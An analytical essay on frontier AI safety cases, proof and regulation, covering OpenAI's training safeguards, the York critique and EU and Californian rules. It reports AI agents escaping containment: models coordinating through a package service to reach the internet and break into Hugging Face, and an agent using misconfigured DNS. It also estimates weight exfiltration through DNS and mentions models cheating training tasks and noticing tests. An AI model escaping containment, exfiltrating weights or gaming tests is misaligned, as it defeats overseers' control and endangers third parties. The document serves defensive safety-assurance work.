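According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation must cover how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors it for misbehaviour. The training portion includes how the developer finds flawed training tasks that let the model score well by cheating. The developer must also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did.

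Before senior leaders review the safety case, someone else must look for flaws in it, estimate the risk independently and write a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The report is similar to the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run.

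Giving each reviewer a veto is much stricter than taking a majority vote. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each has a 50% chance of rejecting a bad safety case. The case would pass a majority vote half the time but get past three vetoes only one time in eight. However, if each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good cases, vetoes would block about 27% of them, compared with about 3% under a majority vote. The approval of the Nimrod safety case by people who hadn't read the reports suggests that vetoes lose most of their advantage if the reviewers all rely on the same summary.

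卜 does not require formal proof, but some of its rules would make good specifications. For example, a training run must stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. A developer could prove that the system sends a stop command whenever such an alert is not acknowledged by the deadline. The proof would not cover misbehaviour that never triggers an alert, so the developer would still have to test the monitor.

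The guidelines also require a plan for pausing every affected run at once if somebody discovers a problem that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. Auditors must have enough access to check the case. These rules matter for proofs because a proof about the containment software is no longer good evidence once somebody finds a way around it.

A dissent report is only useful if people feel free to write a harsh one. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Either way, a regulator could look for signs of fear in the dissent reports, for instance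 by checking how often they led to changes to the training run.

### Two escapes and what a proof might have caught

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises them as four layers: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring.

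During training, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can yet rely on a model's good intentions alone. Once staff start using the model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so containment matters less. Proof is therefore most useful during training, when the rule can be as simple as "nothing in this cluster can contact the internet". A rule for after release, such as "use the internet only in acceptable ways", is far harder to specify.

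Even the simple rule failed twice in 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated found they could all write files to an internal service for distributing software packages. They used it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, and broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. On 20 September, an agent training on search tasks found a misconfigured DNS service, which translates domain names into internet addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot.

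A proof about the sandbox program alone would probably not have revealed either route, because neither depended on that program violating its specification. A proof about the whole cluster might have revealed them, but only if its mathematical model included the package service and the DNS settings. Building such a model could have been useful even without a finished proof, because the engineers would have had to list every service that a contained agent could reach, though they could have left some out.

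An agent could also send model weights out through the same kind of hole. Suppose each DNS lookup can carry 100 bytes and the agent makes 1,000 lookups a second. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected the September incident within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the job stopped after another two and a half hours. In that time the agent could have sent out about a billion bytes, or 0.05% of a two-terabyte model. The gateway in the running example would block these lookups because they are neither signed transfers nor customer replies, but only if the lookups went through it.

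OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent ways of blocking such traffic. Its strongest models now continually test the containment by trying to break out, so the main evidence that it works is adversarial testing.

OpenAI also built a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The delay arises because the software generating the output keeps a temporary copy of its permission to run. This time limit is another promising target for proof because it is specific and doesn't depend on the model's goals. But the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. If people spent most of the two and a half hours in September deciding what to do, a proved limit would have saved little time. OpenAI now stops the job automatically if monitoring detects contact with the internet. With detection after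 15 minutes and a halt 35 seconds later, the DNS route would have carried about 94 million bytes instead of a billion.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also mention safety cases. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy requires an "affirmative case" for models that might pursue their own goals. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes the policy as requiring the case to identify the most immediate and relevant risks and explain how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold.

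A developer could satisfy either of these clauses without a proof. Anthropic's 2024 sketches of safety cases for more dangerous models relied on interpretability, control and an analysis of what the training process rewards. A policy that leaves the choice of evidence open can adapt as methods improve, which is useful now that proofs have become so much easier to produce. But it also leaves reviewers with no agreed standard for rejecting a case that relies on an irrelevant proof.

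### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think most work on AI safety cases uses the term "safety case" without the engineering methods behind it. Advocates justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation, but that record gives AI developers no reason to expect the same benefits unless they adopt those industries' methods.

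The main thing missing from many frontier AI safety cases is hazard analysis. An engineer normally starts by listing what could cause harm, then removes each hazard if possible. Otherwise, the engineer makes the hazard less likely or less harmful, records the remaining risk and names a person responsible for accepting it. A hazard log tracks this work until the system is retired. According to the York researchers, many frontier AI cases instead begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests haven't found a problem. They contrast this with aircraft, whose safety comes from decisions made throughout their design rather than from test flights without a crash.

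They also criticise Hilton and colleagues (2025), who work on safety cases at the UK institute, for implying that arguments about an organisation's culture are relevant only to less capable systems. Culture seems likely to matter more for more capable systems, because if nobody can inspect a model's aims, more depends on whether staff report problems and whether managers listen.

The critique isn't equally fair to everyone. Buhl and colleagues say developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as deploy, and they count design and training as development. OpenAI's guidelines now also apply before and during training. But its rules for stopping a training run deal with problems after somebody has found them, whereas a hazard analysis is a systematic way of looking for them.

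The York argument has a gap too. It assumes that methods from older industries work, yet Habli, one of its authors, has elsewhere called the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. Some of the methods also need adapting. Risk is usually calculated by combining the probability of harm with its severity. If human extinction counts as infinitely severe, a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-billion chance are both infinite risks, and a developer can't use the calculation to tell which is worse. British regulators ask instead whether risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Under that test, a company can stop adding protection when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but somebody must decide what is disproportionate when the possible harm falls on everyone.

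Feakins and colleagues still seem right to expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks, but their reason is outdated. They cite long-standing doubts about whether formal methods are practical even for modest software. Proofs about such software are now much more practical, and networks remain hard to verify for other reasons, above all the lack of a specification.

Hazard analysis would make proofs more useful, because some of the requirements it produces are precise enough to prove. For example, the gateway requirement "the count after a restart is never lower than before" could become a theorem. Without the list of hazards, the developer has no good way to tell which theorems are worth proving.

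### Greenblatt's doubts

According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. His concern resembles Leveson's concern about confirmation bias.

They reply that a proper safety case is itself a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's objection applies only to the limited form that AI developers have adopted. They suspect the same misunderstanding led Bowen and colleagues to claim that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling case. British military rules, by contrast, require people to keep managing a system's safety until it goes out of service.

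This reply clarifies what a safety case is meant to be, but it doesn't show that companies racing to release models will write that kind. OpenAI's dissent report is a better answer because it supplies some of the evidence on the other side. A developer could also ask the people writing a safety case to record their estimate of the risk before they begin and again when they finish. If their confidence usually rose regardless of what the tests found, that would support Greenblatt's argument.

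### Rules in Europe and California

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs has to write a framework for managing severe risks and give regulators a report on each model that the relevant part of the code covers. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and describe the conditions that would invalidate that justification. This is much of what a safety case contains.

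The code's examples of evidence about a model's behaviour include benchmarks, attempts to break the safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. Its list of possible safety measures also includes techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour. This is the closest the code comes to asking for proof, and developers can choose other measures instead.

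The code's security rules fit the transfer claim well because they require a developer to say which attackers it intends to stop, including criminals and insiders, and the claim's context does this. A proof about the gateway could then be part of the evidence that the protection is adequate, but it would have no special status compared with a report from hired attackers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to TensorFeed's *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework compliance era*. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must also describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised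 transfer by insiders or outsiders. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices align with the Californian law and the European code.

SB 53 doesn't mention formal verification either. A developer could describe its proofs in the framework, or rely entirely on guards and penetration tests. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might have trouble defending a public claim that its weights were "mathematically guaranteed" not to leak if it had proved only that the gateway compares two numbers correctly. The prohibition gives developers a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to say exactly what they have proved.

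Neither set of rules has anything like DO-333, aviation's supplement on formal methods. A similar supplement for frontier AI would be premature for the models themselves, but seems feasible for gateways, access policies and encryption. It would need assessors who can read a specification. OpenAI's *AI policy window* supports two Californian bills that could help create a profession of such assessors, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

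### Three views on how much proof should count

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) imply that the gravest risks call for proof, because a powerful AI system would find the flaw in any weaker assurance. If regulators required proof today, no developer could provide it for a claim such as "this model gives no significant help with biological weapons". The rule would then either prohibit the model or tempt the developer to prove something easier and present it as the same claim. Some supporters may want prohibition, but they could argue for it directly.

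A more modest position is to require or encourage proof wherever people can specify a component precisely. RAND's restricted data centre and ARIA's current cybersecurity projects roughly follow this approach. A regulator could ask for a proof about the code that decides which messages leave the data centre, and for tests and expert judgement about what the model writes in those messages.

Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk, thinks people oversell proof and prefers a portfolio of methods that includes it. Hatfield-Dodds also maintains a practical alternative, Hypothesis, a testing library with about a million users. A programmer states a property, and Hypothesis searches for inputs that violate it. For the daily-limit program, the property might be that it never allows a request larger than `L`. The faulty version would fail as soon as the library tried a large enough number.

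Hatfield-Dodds has three objections. First, even a small language model has billions of weights, far too many for verification tools. Second, a proof that relies on a world model still requires somebody to show that the world model is accurate, and that effort might be better spent thinking directly about what could go wrong. Third, using AI to write verified software is a good idea but doesn't replace work on AI safety. Machine learning will outperform hand-specified programs at many tasks. If a company releases an AI system that only gives advice, somebody will soon put it in a loop that carries out its advice.

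For example, a verified program that recommends which disks to replace in the data centre is harmless on its own. If the developer connects it to a robot that removes disks, they need a new safety case, even though every theorem about the program is still true.

In practice, the second and third positions overlap a great deal, because Hatfield-Dodds also favours verified software. They differ mainly about where the next month of work should go. Several factual questions lie behind the dispute:

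- **How much of the danger involves breaking a rule that somebody could have specified?** Developers could classify their incidents. Contact with the internet from a sealed cluster breaks such a rule, while dangerous advice given to a paying customer may not. If most serious incidents were of the first kind, proof would deserve more of the budget.
- **How accurate can world models be?** A system that controlled something physical, with a guarantee that held up for years against people trying to break it, would count against Hatfield-Dodds's second objection. ARIA's change of direction means that fewer projects are trying to build one.
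- **Will verifiers reach large models?** The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million weights and easy problems. Progress on language models with billions of weights would weaken the first objection, though it wouldn't supply a definition of harm.
- **How often do models recognise tests?** 卜 reports that OpenAI wants to track whether models notice that somebody is testing them and adjust their behaviour. The more often they do, the less a clean test record is worth, and the more a developer needs safeguards that work whatever the model intends.
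- **What does a proof cost?** Hatfield-Dodds gave the talk in October 2024, before agents could produce proofs as long as seL4's in weeks. That strengthens the case for proofs about software. It does nothing to close the gap between a theorem and the real data centre.

People who agree on all of these could still disagree about values. Two people might both believe that nobody can prove a model safe and that the risk of catastrophe, estimated from tests, is one in 1,000. One could conclude that the developer should stop, and the other that the benefits justify going ahead.

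### What a reviewer should demand with a proof

A reviewer who receives a proof as part of a safety case should ask for five things. The table gives possible entries for the gateway.

| Item | Entry for the gateway |
|---|---|
| Specification | The exact formal statement, a translation into ordinary language, and test cases that a person decided without looking at the code |
| Assumptions | `sent` is accurate, even after a restart; the gateway handles one request at a time; `L` is one billion |
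| Trusted base | The compiler, processor, network card and proof checker, and any axioms that somebody added |
| Covered version | A hash of the compiled program, the type of server and the settings |
| Conditions for renewal | Any change to the code, compiler, hardware or settings; any new network link; any incident that contradicts an assumption |

Each assumption needs an owner and its own evidence. For the assumption "the gateway handles one request at a time", the safety case could cite a load test and name the engineer who will repeat it after an upgrade. The reviewer should treat an assumption with neither an owner nor evidence as an open hazard. If an AI system wrote the proof, the reviewer also needs the history of the specification and a list of the properties the system failed to prove.

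A hash lets an ordinary program check that each server is running the version of the code covered by the proof. The developer should check every server, because a sample can easily miss a few. If five of 200 servers run an old version, an inspector who picks 20 at random has only about a 41% chance of finding any of them.

Developers are most likely to neglect renewal, since a proof doesn't wear out like a fuel pipe. Some changes, such as an edit to the gateway's code, require a new proof, and the old version of the code should stay in service until there is one. Other changes leave the theorem true but undermine the claim it supports. An agent that reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS service, as in September, would have shown that traffic can bypass the gateway. Redoing the proof wouldn't fix this, so the developer would have to suspend the transfer claim, close the route and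 reinspect the network before relying on the proof again.
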